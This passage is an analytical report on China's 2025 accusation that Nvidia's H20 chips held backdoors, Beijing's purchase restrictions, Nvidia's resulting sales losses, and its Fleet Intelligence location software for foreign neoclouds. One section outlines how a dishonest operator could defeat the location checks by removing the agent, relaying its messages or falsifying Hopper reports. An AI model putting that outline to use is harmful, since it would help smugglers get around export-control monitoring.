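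The Financial Times reported later that month that three agencies had acted together, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. The CAC reportedly told the biggest technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop placing new H20 orders until the government finished a national security review. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. The industry ministry also took part. The notices were informal, but companies had reason to comply because the CAC could impose substantial fines.

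Beijing published none of these notices, so the evidence for them comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Without a public review, Nvidia had no ruling to challenge, and its customers did not know when to expect an answer.

In September the CAC moved against another product, the RTX Pro 6000D, a graphics card Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American rules. The Financial Times reported on 17 September that the regulator had told companies, again including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands. Reuters had reported a day earlier that demand was weak because the card was expensive for what it could do, so the regulator's instruction may have cost Nvidia less than it seemed to.

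### How much security explains

The notices dealt with new purchases. No report describes an instruction to remove the H20s that Chinese data centres were already running or to disconnect them from the internet. If officials had mainly feared a kill switch, one would expect them to worry about those chips, since they were the ones an American order could have stopped.

The NDRC's request also covered every Nvidia chip, although the backdoor accusation was about the H20. A regulator could reasonably distrust all of them, because they all run firmware that Nvidia signs. But the CAC never publicly accused the RTX Pro 6000D of having a backdoor, and it apparently did not need to do so to stop the orders.

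The H200 is a better test. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell this stronger chip to approved Chinese customers. In late January 2026, while Jensen Huang was visiting China, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand, mostly for three large internet companies. The CAC had summoned Nvidia over the much weaker H20 about six months earlier.

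Nothing publicly known about the H200 makes it safer than the H20. Both are Hopper chips based on the same silicon design, and both run firmware signed by Nvidia, so a Chinese official who thought Nvidia could hide a shutdown function in one would have the same reason to suspect the other. The differences that matter to a buyer are in performance. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed, which is nearly seven times the H20's, and has 141 GB of memory, compared with 96 GB on the H20.

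The terms of sale arguably made the H200 riskier than the H20. Washington collected 25 per cent of the proceeds as a tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The American rule of January 2026 also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export. H20s could travel to China from factories in Asia, but H200s had to pass through the United States, where an intelligence agency could more easily tamper with them. Zhou Hongyi had warned about this kind of tampering in 2025.

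Beijing's approval of the H200 does not prove that the security charge was insincere. Officials may have thought both chips carried the same risk and that only the H200 was useful enough to justify it. They let in far fewer H200s than the January report suggested. But if officials could tolerate the risk in a chip that companies badly needed, then the H20's usefulness and the quality of the Chinese alternatives each mattered at least as much as the H20's safety.

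### Micron and Intel

Two earlier cases show that an American chipmaker can face a security accusation in China even when nobody has proposed adding a governance feature to its products.

The CAC reviewed Micron's memory chips in 2023, when no one in Congress was asking for location checks in them. The regulator announced that the chips had "relatively serious" cybersecurity problems but never published what the problems were. The review may have been a response to US restrictions in the preceding months. In October 2022 Washington restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and in December it blacklisted YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory.

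Micron told investors in June 2023 that the ruling put at risk roughly half of its revenue from companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong, which accounted for about a quarter of its total revenue. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered.

In October 2024, the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group, called for a review of Intel. It complained of frequent vulnerabilities and high failure rates, and alleged that a component called the Management Engine was a backdoor. The Management Engine is a small processor that runs separately from the main one. On some business computers it does allow remote control, but Intel built it for customers, whose own technicians can use it to manage their machines, and no law required it. Intel earned about a quarter of its revenue in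 China, so a review could have hurt it badly, but the government did not publicly open one.

Micron likely suffered while Intel escaped because Chinese buyers could replace Micron's products more easily. A remote-control function does not explain the difference, since Intel was the company that had one. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, sold memory similar to Micron's, and China had its own manufacturers. Intel's server processors were harder to give up because so much software had been written for them. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but the same reasoning fits Nvidia's chips. Huawei and other Chinese companies could offer something close to the H20 but not to the H200.

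These cases also limit what anyone can infer from the H20 dispute. Beijing had made accusations before without American proposals for location checks to draw on, so Nvidia might have faced one in 2025 even if no American politician had ever mentioned such checks. The proposals did make the charge easier to write and more believable.

### Making room for Chinese chips

Beijing's conduct since August 2025 best fits the pattern of a government trying to help its own chipmakers. Such a government would block foreign products that its chipmakers could replace, admit those they could not, and keep doing so after a particular dispute had ended.

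The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that Chinese officials had compared domestic processors with the Nvidia products Washington allowed into China and concluded that the domestic ones were as good or better. That would explain the order against the RTX Pro 6000D even if security concerns played no part.

The Information reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips for training AI models. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The H20 suits inference much better than training, so it was competing in the part of the market where Beijing later favored Chinese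 chips. The July 2026 guidance came too late to prove what officials thought in August 2025, but it is consistent with the questions they were asking buyers then.

Prices suggest that the government, not the companies, held back orders. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Shortages elsewhere may have helped raise the price, but companies that had lost confidence in Nvidia's chips would be unlikely to have paid so much for them.

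One difficulty with this explanation is timing. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20 in favour of domestic chips, but the companies kept buying it in large numbers. If the policy already existed, something else must have made officials enforce it in the summer of 2025. They may have decided that Chinese chips had become good enough, or the American remarks of July may have provoked them. The security charge could also have helped, because it is harder for a company to defend buying a chip suspected of having a backdoor than one that is only foreign.

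Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, another weaker Nvidia product that complies with American rules. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list prices. Beijing may still block the deliveries. If it lets the cards in, officials have presumably accepted that Chinese factories cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

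### Lutnick's remarks

On 15 July 2025, the day after Nvidia announced that it would resume sales, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on CNBC. He said America was selling China its fourth-best chip, and aimed to stay one step ahead of what the Chinese could build so that they kept buying. Newsio (2025) quotes him as saying that Washington wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

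According to the Financial Times, Chinese officials found this insulting and looked for ways to stop companies from buying the H20. The timing fits, since the CAC summoned Nvidia 16 days after the interview. If Huang was right that Chinese officials had earlier urged him to obtain licences for the chip, something had changed their minds by late July.

Lutnick's remarks are best understood as the event that led Chinese officials to enforce a policy they already favoured. Anger alone would explain a short boycott of the "fourth best" chip, but not why Beijing was equally reluctant in 2026 to admit large numbers of the much better H200, which Washington was offering. Lutnick had also told Chinese planners that the United States was selling them chips to keep them dependent, and they had reason to object to that however politely he put it. AsiaOne was still reporting in November 2026 that Beijing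 was holding back the H200 because it worried about dependence on American technology.

The evidence that the insult motivated Chinese officials comes mainly from one newspaper's unnamed sources. Officials who wanted to restrict the H20 for industrial reasons might also have preferred to blame an American's rude remarks, although the remarks were certainly rude enough to make that explanation believable.

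### The share of sales promised to Washington

Nvidia's agreement to pay the US government part of its Chinese revenue became public on 10 August 2025. The CAC had summoned Nvidia ten days earlier, and officials had been sending notices for several weeks. The agreement cannot have caused the summons or the notices unless Beijing learned of it privately.

The payment due to the US Treasury on H20 sales could have made Chinese officials less willing to relent. A Chinese company that bought an H20 would in effect have been sending money to the US government, and Nvidia might have raised its prices to cover the payment. Fortune (2025) reported that the payment was a share of revenue, so Nvidia would have owed it even on a sale that made no profit. Engadget incorrectly describes it as a share of profits.

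Beijing later approved some purchases of the H200, on which Washington wanted a larger share, 25 per cent, which suggests that this payment was not a main objection. The agreement was also still vague when Chinese orders stopped. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on 27 August that the American government had not published a regulation implementing it, and only a few Chinese customers had received American licences by then.

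### Bargaining in the trade talks

The H20 was part of the trade negotiations before the CAC became involved. According to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025), Lutnick said in the same interview that Washington had linked the renewed sales to a deal on magnets made from rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. The Stockholm talks followed, days before the summons.

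If China was refusing the H20 as a bargaining tactic, it more likely wanted something better than the H20 itself, which Washington had already conceded. By showing that it could do without the chip, China would deny that Washington had done it a favour, and it might get a stronger offer. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component that Chinese makers of AI chips badly needed. After Trump met Xi Jinping that autumn, Washington offered a better chip, the H200.

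If Beijing had been bargaining for better chips, it would have taken them at that point. Instead, it let in small numbers and left the rest waiting outside the mainland, even though the two governments had agreed to a truce. Trade bargaining may well have influenced when the CAC acted and how publicly, but a preference for Chinese chips explains Beijing's actions over the following year much better.

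### Nvidia's losses before the summons

Nvidia's annual report for the year to 26 January 2025 gives revenue from China, including Hong Kong, as $17.1 billion, or 13 per cent of the total. That was a record in dollars, but China's share had fallen from 21 per cent two years earlier because sales elsewhere grew faster. The figure counts customers by billing address and includes products such as graphics cards for games, so it is not a measure of H20 sales.

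In the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China, yet it still billed $2.8 billion to Chinese addresses, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier, as Fortune (2025) noted. Only the H20 figures help to measure what the accusation cost Nvidia. The table lists them, followed by the H200 figures, for the quarters in which Nvidia's reporting was clearest.

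| Quarter ending | Sales to China | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s, before the licence rule | $2.5 billion of H20s that Nvidia could not ship; $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments |
| 27 July 2025 | No H20s | About $8 billion of expected H20 sales lost; $650 million of H20s sold outside China |
| 26 October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s | Nvidia had hoped for up to $5 billion |
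| 25 January 2026 | No H200s | Washington had approved small numbers |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips | Nvidia then stopped shipping them |

The American licence rule of April 2025 caused the losses in the first two rows. Nvidia first estimated the charge at $5.5 billion, then reduced it to $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. It lost $2.5 billion in sales in the April quarter and, by its own estimate, about $8 billion in the next, for a total of about $10.5 billion.

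The $8 billion estimate of what Nvidia could have sold assumes that Chinese purchases would have kept growing. This is plausible, since customers had ordered heavily in early 2025, but nobody can check it. Asianet Newsable reported that actual H20 revenue fell by $4 billion between the two quarters, from $4.6 billion to the $650 million that Nvidia sold to a customer outside China.

Adding the charge to the lost sales would count part of the loss twice, because Nvidia would have filled some of those orders with the stock it wrote off. When it sold H20s outside China, Nvidia also recovered $180 million of what it had set aside.

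The July quarter closed four days before the CAC summoned Nvidia, so the accusation cannot have caused any of these losses. The next quarter falls almost entirely after the summons, which makes it easier to separate the two causes.

### Sales after the summons

Nvidia left the H20 out of the forecast it published with its results on 27 August 2025. Kress said the company might sell between $2 billion and $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter if "geopolitical issues" receded. They did not, and Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*.

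In November, Kress said that large orders had never materialised "due to geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China" (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025). She did not specifically blame the backdoor accusation, and "geopolitical issues" could refer to the actions of the US or the Chinese government. Nvidia also had an interest in emphasising Chinese competition, which supported its argument that export controls were helping its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected its data-centre chip sales to China to stay near zero in the following quarter.

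The H200 probably brought Nvidia little revenue from China before the end of July 2026. Kress said in February that Washington had approved small amounts for Chinese customers, but that Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let any in. In mid-July an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, said that deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

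Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Before the licence rule, this would have been a poor quarter for the H20 alone. The sales made up only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion. On 17 November Kress, by then the interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

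Beijing was partly responsible. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong that month because China had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run the chips that must stay there. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, far less than any plausible price for an H200. Either most of the chips were unsold or sold in another quarter, or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

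Washington was also making sales harder. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). Huang had resigned five days before the results, and Caixin described the new management as noticeably more cautious about China. When he returned on 23 November, the Global Times warned its readers not to expect looser American controls and called for greater self-reliance in chips. Neither newspaper's account depends on a backdoor in the H20, and it would be unreasonable to blame the November 2026 halt on an accusation made 15 months earlier.

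### The most the accusation could have cost

If the CAC's accusation was all that prevented the sales Kress hoped for in August 2025, it cost Nvidia $4.95 billion in revenue that quarter, the difference between the hoped-for $5 billion of H20 sales and the actual $50 million. That is about 9 per cent of the $57.0 billion of revenue that Nvidia (2025) reported for the quarter. If Washington had taken its 15 per cent, Nvidia would have kept about $4.2 billion of the lost sales. Most of that would have been profit, because the company had already written off much of its H20 stock.

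Kress also said that Nvidia could supply more if customers ordered more, so $5 billion is not a strict limit. A more generous ceiling uses the $8 billion of H20s that Nvidia thought it could have sold in a single quarter before the American rule. Two quarters at that rate would come to $16 billion by late January 2026. This assumes that Washington would have licensed every buyer, that Chinese customers would not have waited for a better chip, and that Huawei would have taken no business from Nvidia. It excludes the RTX Pro 6000D, for which Nvidia published no figure. Extending the calculation beyond January would be of little use, because by then customers wanted the H200.

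The CAC's backdoor accusation may have caused none of the lost orders. The NDRC had asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips, and that request alone might have stopped the orders. The September order against the RTX Pro 6000D shows that officials could block a product without making public accusations about it.

The true figure lies somewhere between these limits, and better accounts would not reveal it, because no comparable group of buyers heard only the accusation. The same few companies received the CAC's instruction and the NDRC's request within weeks of each other, while many were still waiting for American licences. They also knew Nvidia was discussing a stronger successor to the H20 with Washington, which gave them a reason to delay even if they trusted the chip.

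If officials used the security charge to promote Chinese chips, it makes little sense to divide Nvidia's loss between the charge and the policy of promoting those chips. It is more useful to ask whether officials could have achieved the same result without the charge. Their September 2024 advice had failed to stop H20 purchases, which suggests that the charge added something. But the 2025 notices came from more agencies and with a threat of fines, so they might have worked without the charge.

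The accusation did less damage than the American rule, which cost Nvidia about $10.5 billion of sales in less than four months. That was more than twice the most Nvidia expected to sell in the first quarter after the summons. The rule also left Nvidia with few licensed customers whom Beijing could discourage from buying.

### The share price

Investors did not treat the summons as a serious loss. Nvidia's shares fell less than 1 per cent on 31 July 2025, the first day of American trading after the news, from about $179 to $178. They fell a further 2.3 per cent on 1 August, to just under $174, but much of the market also fell that day, after a poor American jobs report and new tariffs. On 4 August, the next trading day, they closed at $180, higher than before the summons.

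Nvidia's market value fell by roughly $135 billion over the two days, about 27 times the sales it might have hoped to make from the H20 that quarter. The whole stock market also fell during that time, so this figure does not measure what the CAC's accusation cost Nvidia.

Earlier news about the same chip had moved the shares much more. They fell nearly 7 per cent on 16 April, after Nvidia disclosed the licence rule and its expected charge, and rose 4 per cent on 15 July, after it announced that sales would resume. If investors had believed on 31 July that the CAC was about to end those sales, the shares should have lost much of the July gain. Either investors expected Nvidia to satisfy the regulator, or they had never counted on much revenue from the H20. The share price does not show which, and the instructions to buyers, which did hurt sales, were still mostly secret.

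The shares also fell about 3 per cent, to $176.08, in overnight trading after the August results, according to Asianet Newsable. Nvidia had both left the H20 out of its forecast and reported data-centre sales of $41.1 billion, slightly below the $41.3 billion some analysts had expected.

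## Nvidia's own location software, 2025 to 2026

While Chinese orders for the H20 were dwindling in autumn 2025, Nvidia was privately demonstrating software that could show which country a chip was in. Reuters revealed the software that December, four months after Reber's post, and Nvidia confirmed the report on the 10th, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Installation was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the software.

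### The December 2025 announcement

An unnamed Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would estimate a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, with accuracy similar to that of "other internet-based services". That probably means it would usually identify the correct country, as websites do when they use a visitor's internet connection to estimate location. Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation than the Hopper generation, and was considering what it could do for older chips.

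Nvidia described the software in a blog post about keeping data centres running. The post covers power spikes, overheating and failing parts. It mentions location only to explain how customers can group their machines, and does not mention smuggling or export controls. Nvidia may have wanted to avoid alarming Beijing, since Trump had said that week that he would let the company sell the H200 in China.

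Nvidia also wrote that its chips "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Reber's denial in August had covered backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The new denial left out spyware and added hardware tracking, but it did not cover software tracking, and Nvidia had just confirmed that it had built location software.

In a separate statement, Nvidia told Reuters that "there is no kill switch" and that neither it nor any other remote party could disable its chips. It described the data as "read only", meaning its servers receive information from the chip but cannot write anything back. Tom's Hardware pointed out that if Nvidia found smuggled chips in China with the software, it could not switch them off but could probably work out how they got there.

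### What the agent reports

Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026). It is free. The customer installs an "agent", a small program that runs on each server and sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. The agent monitors each AI chip's power use, temperature, clock speed, workload, memory and errors, along with the server's processor, disks, network use and drivers (Nvidia, 2026). The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period.

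A location check needs far less data than Fleet Intelligence collects. Data-centre operators already keep such records on their own machines, but Fleet Intelligence also sends them to Nvidia. From a year of power and workload data, Nvidia could tell when a company trained a model and for how long. Nvidia calls the data "customer managed and customizable", and the software agent can save it to local files instead of sending it. Nvidia has not made clear whether customers who have to use the software may withhold data in this way.

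On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the agent also performs attestation by sending the chip's signed report to another Nvidia service, which returns a pass or a fail. According to Nvidia, these checks run daily or whenever the customer asks. They show that a chip is genuine and has not been tampered with, but not where it is.

Location is the least documented part of the system. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, a newly registered machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer places it in a "compute zone", such as a data centre, a state or a country. The accuracy of that label depends on the customer. Neither the guide nor the May announcement describes an automatic location check, so the main public evidence for the timing method is still the official's statement to Reuters.

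### What a dishonest operator could do

If a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur registered 2,000 Blackwell chips and later moved half of them to Shenzhen, it could uninstall the agent from the moved servers with one or two commands. Those chips would stop reporting, and Nvidia or BIS would have to notice this and ask to see them.

The company could instead leave the agent running and route its messages through a server in Kuala Lumpur, so that they seemed to come from Malaysia. If Nvidia's servers time a reply that the chip has to sign, the round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen adds about 25 milliseconds, which could reveal that the chip is not in Malaysia. If they time only ordinary network messages, the Kuala Lumpur server could answer in the chip's place and avoid that delay. Nvidia does not appear to have published which method it uses.

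Reports about Hopper chips are easier to fake. Nvidia's *DEB Installation*, a page of technical instructions, confirms that Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper only without attestation. A dishonest operator could therefore alter the agent to report Hopper chips that were no longer there, and there would be no signature to check the report against. This gap is serious because many of the Chinese projects in the Reuters review of procurement documents relied on H100s and H200s, both Hopper chips.

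Gu and colleagues' study of the H100 showed that Hopper chips can produce signed reports. But Nvidia designed that function for confidential computing, while Fleet Intelligence attests chips running in their ordinary mode. That may be why Fleet Intelligence leaves Hopper out, though Nvidia gives no reason.

### What outsiders can inspect

Nvidia has published the agent's source code under a licence that lets anyone read and change it, so a Chinese engineer could look through it for a shutdown command. Customers can also write a sample of the agent's output to a file to see what it would send. This gives them a much better basis for trust than Reber offered in August 2025, when he asked readers to rely mostly on Nvidia's record.

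The rest of the system is harder to examine because Nvidia runs the cloud service and much of the chips' firmware remains closed. The agent runs on the customer's server but depends on an Nvidia package with "proprietary" in its name. The open code is therefore good evidence of what the agent does, but it reveals very little about the chip's capabilities. Nvidia could also add functions to the agent later, although customers could read each new version before installing it.

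### Foster's account of what Nvidia said in private

On 12 November 2026 MIT Technology Review reported a claim by Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement the bill's safeguards. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying "They never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, so Foster is the only source for the claim, and he benefits if people believe it.

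Foster's account of Nvidia's admission is still plausible, because Nvidia had by then released software meant to locate chips. The admission may also have been minor. The bill would accept inspections, company statements or timed signals, and Foster's "this" could refer to any of them. Nvidia would concede little by agreeing that it could send an inspector to a data centre. According to MIT Technology Review, the most demanding option would have a chip signal its location when it came online, and Foster's remark does not show that Nvidia had agreed it could do that for every chip.

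The magazine judged that the private admission went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. The difference seems slight, because CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Foster's account is more awkward for the Semiconductor Industry Association. In March 2026, the association called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", three months after Nvidia, one of its members, confirmed it had built location software.

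Foster said he had not asked why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily. He said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Under that bill, an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and could not connect until someone had verified it. The bill resembles his May 2025 proposal and would give Chinese officials a stronger reason to fear a kill switch than anything in the Chip Security Act.

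### The requirement for foreign neoclouds

On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that Nvidia had already begun requiring computing providers in the region to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia cloud partners.

On 30 November, Nvidia went further and said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It said it would also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

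Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. This is about a third of the 300,000 H20s that Nvidia reportedly ordered from TSMC in July 2025, and fewer than the 140,000 chips that CAIS Action Fund estimates were smuggled into China in 2024. Some of the 100,000 are probably in the United States, since one of the first users was Lambda, an American cloud company. Owners of chips there do not yet need to disprove smuggling into China.

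The release left out much that a customer would want to know. Voltgrid News and 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, identified these gaps between them:

- when the requirement begins
- which generations of chip it covers
- whether neoclouds must install the software on chips they already own
- what happens to a company that refuses
- whether BIS will receive data outside its audits

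If a company refuses, Nvidia could stop selling to it, but Nvidia says it could not turn off the chips the company already has. A requirement that covered Hopper-generation chips would rely on reports that operators can falsify, but excluding those chips would leave out many of the ones smugglers want.

The release also made no exception for China, so the requirement as worded would apply to a Chinese neocloud that bought H200s under an American licence. That company might have to send data about its chips to an American manufacturer, for use in audits by the American government. Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China by then, so this may not happen soon. But such an arrangement would be much closer to what the CAC feared in July 2025 than anything anyone has shown about the H20.

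### Megaspeed and the hearings in Congress

Nvidia published the release the day before Jensen Huang was due to face Congress. Lawmakers particularly wanted to know about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had bought Nvidia chips and was under American investigation over suspected smuggling to China. According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, although it says the government never formally told it to.

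In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country its chips were operating in. Customers could choose to install the software, which would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. It was to be available first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia described the software as a tool for monitoring the health and performance of data center GPUs, and said that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors.

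On 1 December two House committees questioned Huang in private for 11 hours. His prepared statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to the Republican majority's summary, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, after previously denying it.

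Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). PBS News reported that Huang said he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

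Besides the hearings, Nvidia had to worry about Congress, which was close to adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, and the Justice Department, which was prosecuting smugglers. The Senate Banking Committee published a letter to Nvidia that questioned the company's compliance and quoted its warning to investors that breaking the rules could lead to fines and criminal sanctions. Better records of where chips were would help Nvidia answer the questions Huang had struggled with. By acting before Congress passed the bill, Nvidia could also hope to influence the eventual rules.

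Nvidia also had less to lose in China than in August 2025, since its licensed sales there were only about 2 per cent of its revenue when it halted them. Displeasing Washington had become riskier for the company than displeasing Beijing, so the requirement is weak evidence that Nvidia had come to think location checks were a good idea.

### Whether Nvidia contradicted itself

The table compares Reber's post with what Nvidia did afterwards.

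| Property | Post of August 2025 | Software of December 2025 | Requirement of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware or software | Opposed hardwired controls and supported open software | Software with an open-source agent | The same |
| Optional or required | Defended optional software | Optional | Required for neoclouds outside the United States |
| Location or shutdown | Opposed shutdown and did not mention location checks | Location and monitoring, no shutdown | The same |
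| Who controls it | The user | The customer installs it and can remove it | The customer runs it, but Nvidia makes it a condition |

Nvidia's December 2025 software is consistent with Reber's August post because Nvidia had disclosed it, customers could decline it, and it could not disable a chip. If Nvidia was already working on it in August, Reber's praise for optional software would have been a convenient way to prepare for its release.

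The requirement is harder to reconcile with Reber's post. He wrote that optional software under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor. Compulsory software isn't one either, so Nvidia has not strictly contradicted him. But his defence of such software depended on the customer's knowledge and consent, and a neocloud that can't run its business without Nvidia's chips consents to Fleet Intelligence only in the sense that it signs the contract. The requirement conflicts more directly with the announcement of December 2025, in which Nvidia called the service "opt-in" and "optional".

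Some press coverage makes the change look larger. 3DTested reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was urging policymakers to abandon "hardware-level tracking", although Reber had not mentioned tracking. Even if Nvidia had opposed hardware-level tracking, it could answer that Fleet Intelligence is software. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the company's new compliance measures depart from its past opposition to tighter controls. That seems a fair description of Nvidia's politics, but its position on kill switches has not changed.

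In July 2025 the CAC cited claims that Nvidia could track, locate and remotely disable its chips (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia has since released Fleet Intelligence, which can track and locate them, but still denies that it can disable them. Chinese officials could reasonably say that they had anticipated the direction of American policy. However, Fleet Intelligence does not prove that the H20 contained a tracker, because it is a separate program that the customer has to install.

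### Reactions in China and among customers

The Chinese government does not appear to have responded publicly to the requirement by 5 December 2026. The article on 凤凰网 was neutral and cautioned readers not to think of Fleet Intelligence as a GPS device built into the chip or a remote shutdown system. A technology news site posted it on the portal's self-publishing platform, so it is weak evidence of what officials think.

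Beijing's earlier conduct is more informative. In July 2025, the CAC summoned Nvidia over American proposals for location checks. In late January 2026, about seven weeks after Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software, Beijing reportedly still approved the first purchases of the H200, which Chinese companies badly wanted. Officials had little reason to object to the software yet, because it was optional and Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, which it could not sell in China.

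The clearest reaction from a business affected by the new rules comes from International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a regional hub in Malaysia. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company's head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, as saying of the software, "by all means, we're going to do it", if it would help his customers get approval for chips. He was more worried about the Commerce Department's new licensing rules, which he said put honest Malaysian customers through another layer of compliance. One reseller cannot speak for Southeast Asia, and he would not be the one handing over data about a data centre, but his reasoning supports the argument that buyers will accept location checks in return for better access to chips.

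There is no documented case so far of Nvidia losing an order because of Fleet Intelligence. This is weak evidence that the requirement is harmless, because Nvidia had announced it only five days earlier and had not said when it would begin. It is also too early to know whether Gulf buyers will object, or whether AMD will try to win customers by asking less of them. Any such advantage might not last, since the Chip Security Act would also cover AMD's advanced chips.

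If foreign neoclouds buy less from Nvidia in 2027, several other new restrictions could be responsible. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes a complaint that "it will definitely hurt business" about a reported Nvidia rule that foreign cloud companies must earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, describes sellers who refused to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese companies. A neocloud with many Chinese clients would probably lose far more from either rule than from installing a monitoring program.

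## What it costs a chipmaker to build such features before a law requires them

Nvidia made location software compulsory for foreign neoclouds only when Congress was close to passing a law. One would expect a company to wait if acting first loses it customers and brings little in return. People usually cite the H20 dispute as an example of this, though Nvidia had not acted first when the CAC accused it.

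### Why going first might not pay

Suppose two American companies offer similar AI chips to a cloud provider in the Gulf, and only one company's chips have a location check. The provider already knows where its chips are, so it gains little from the check. The data might also reach Washington, or a later update might do more than measure location. If price and performance are equal, the provider will probably buy the chips without the check.

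The main benefit of these features, fewer smuggled chips in China, goes to the American public, and rivals that don't build them benefit too. A chipmaker that builds them might even lose some sales, because every smuggled chip was first sold to someone. This matters less when chips are scarce and legitimate buyers are waiting.

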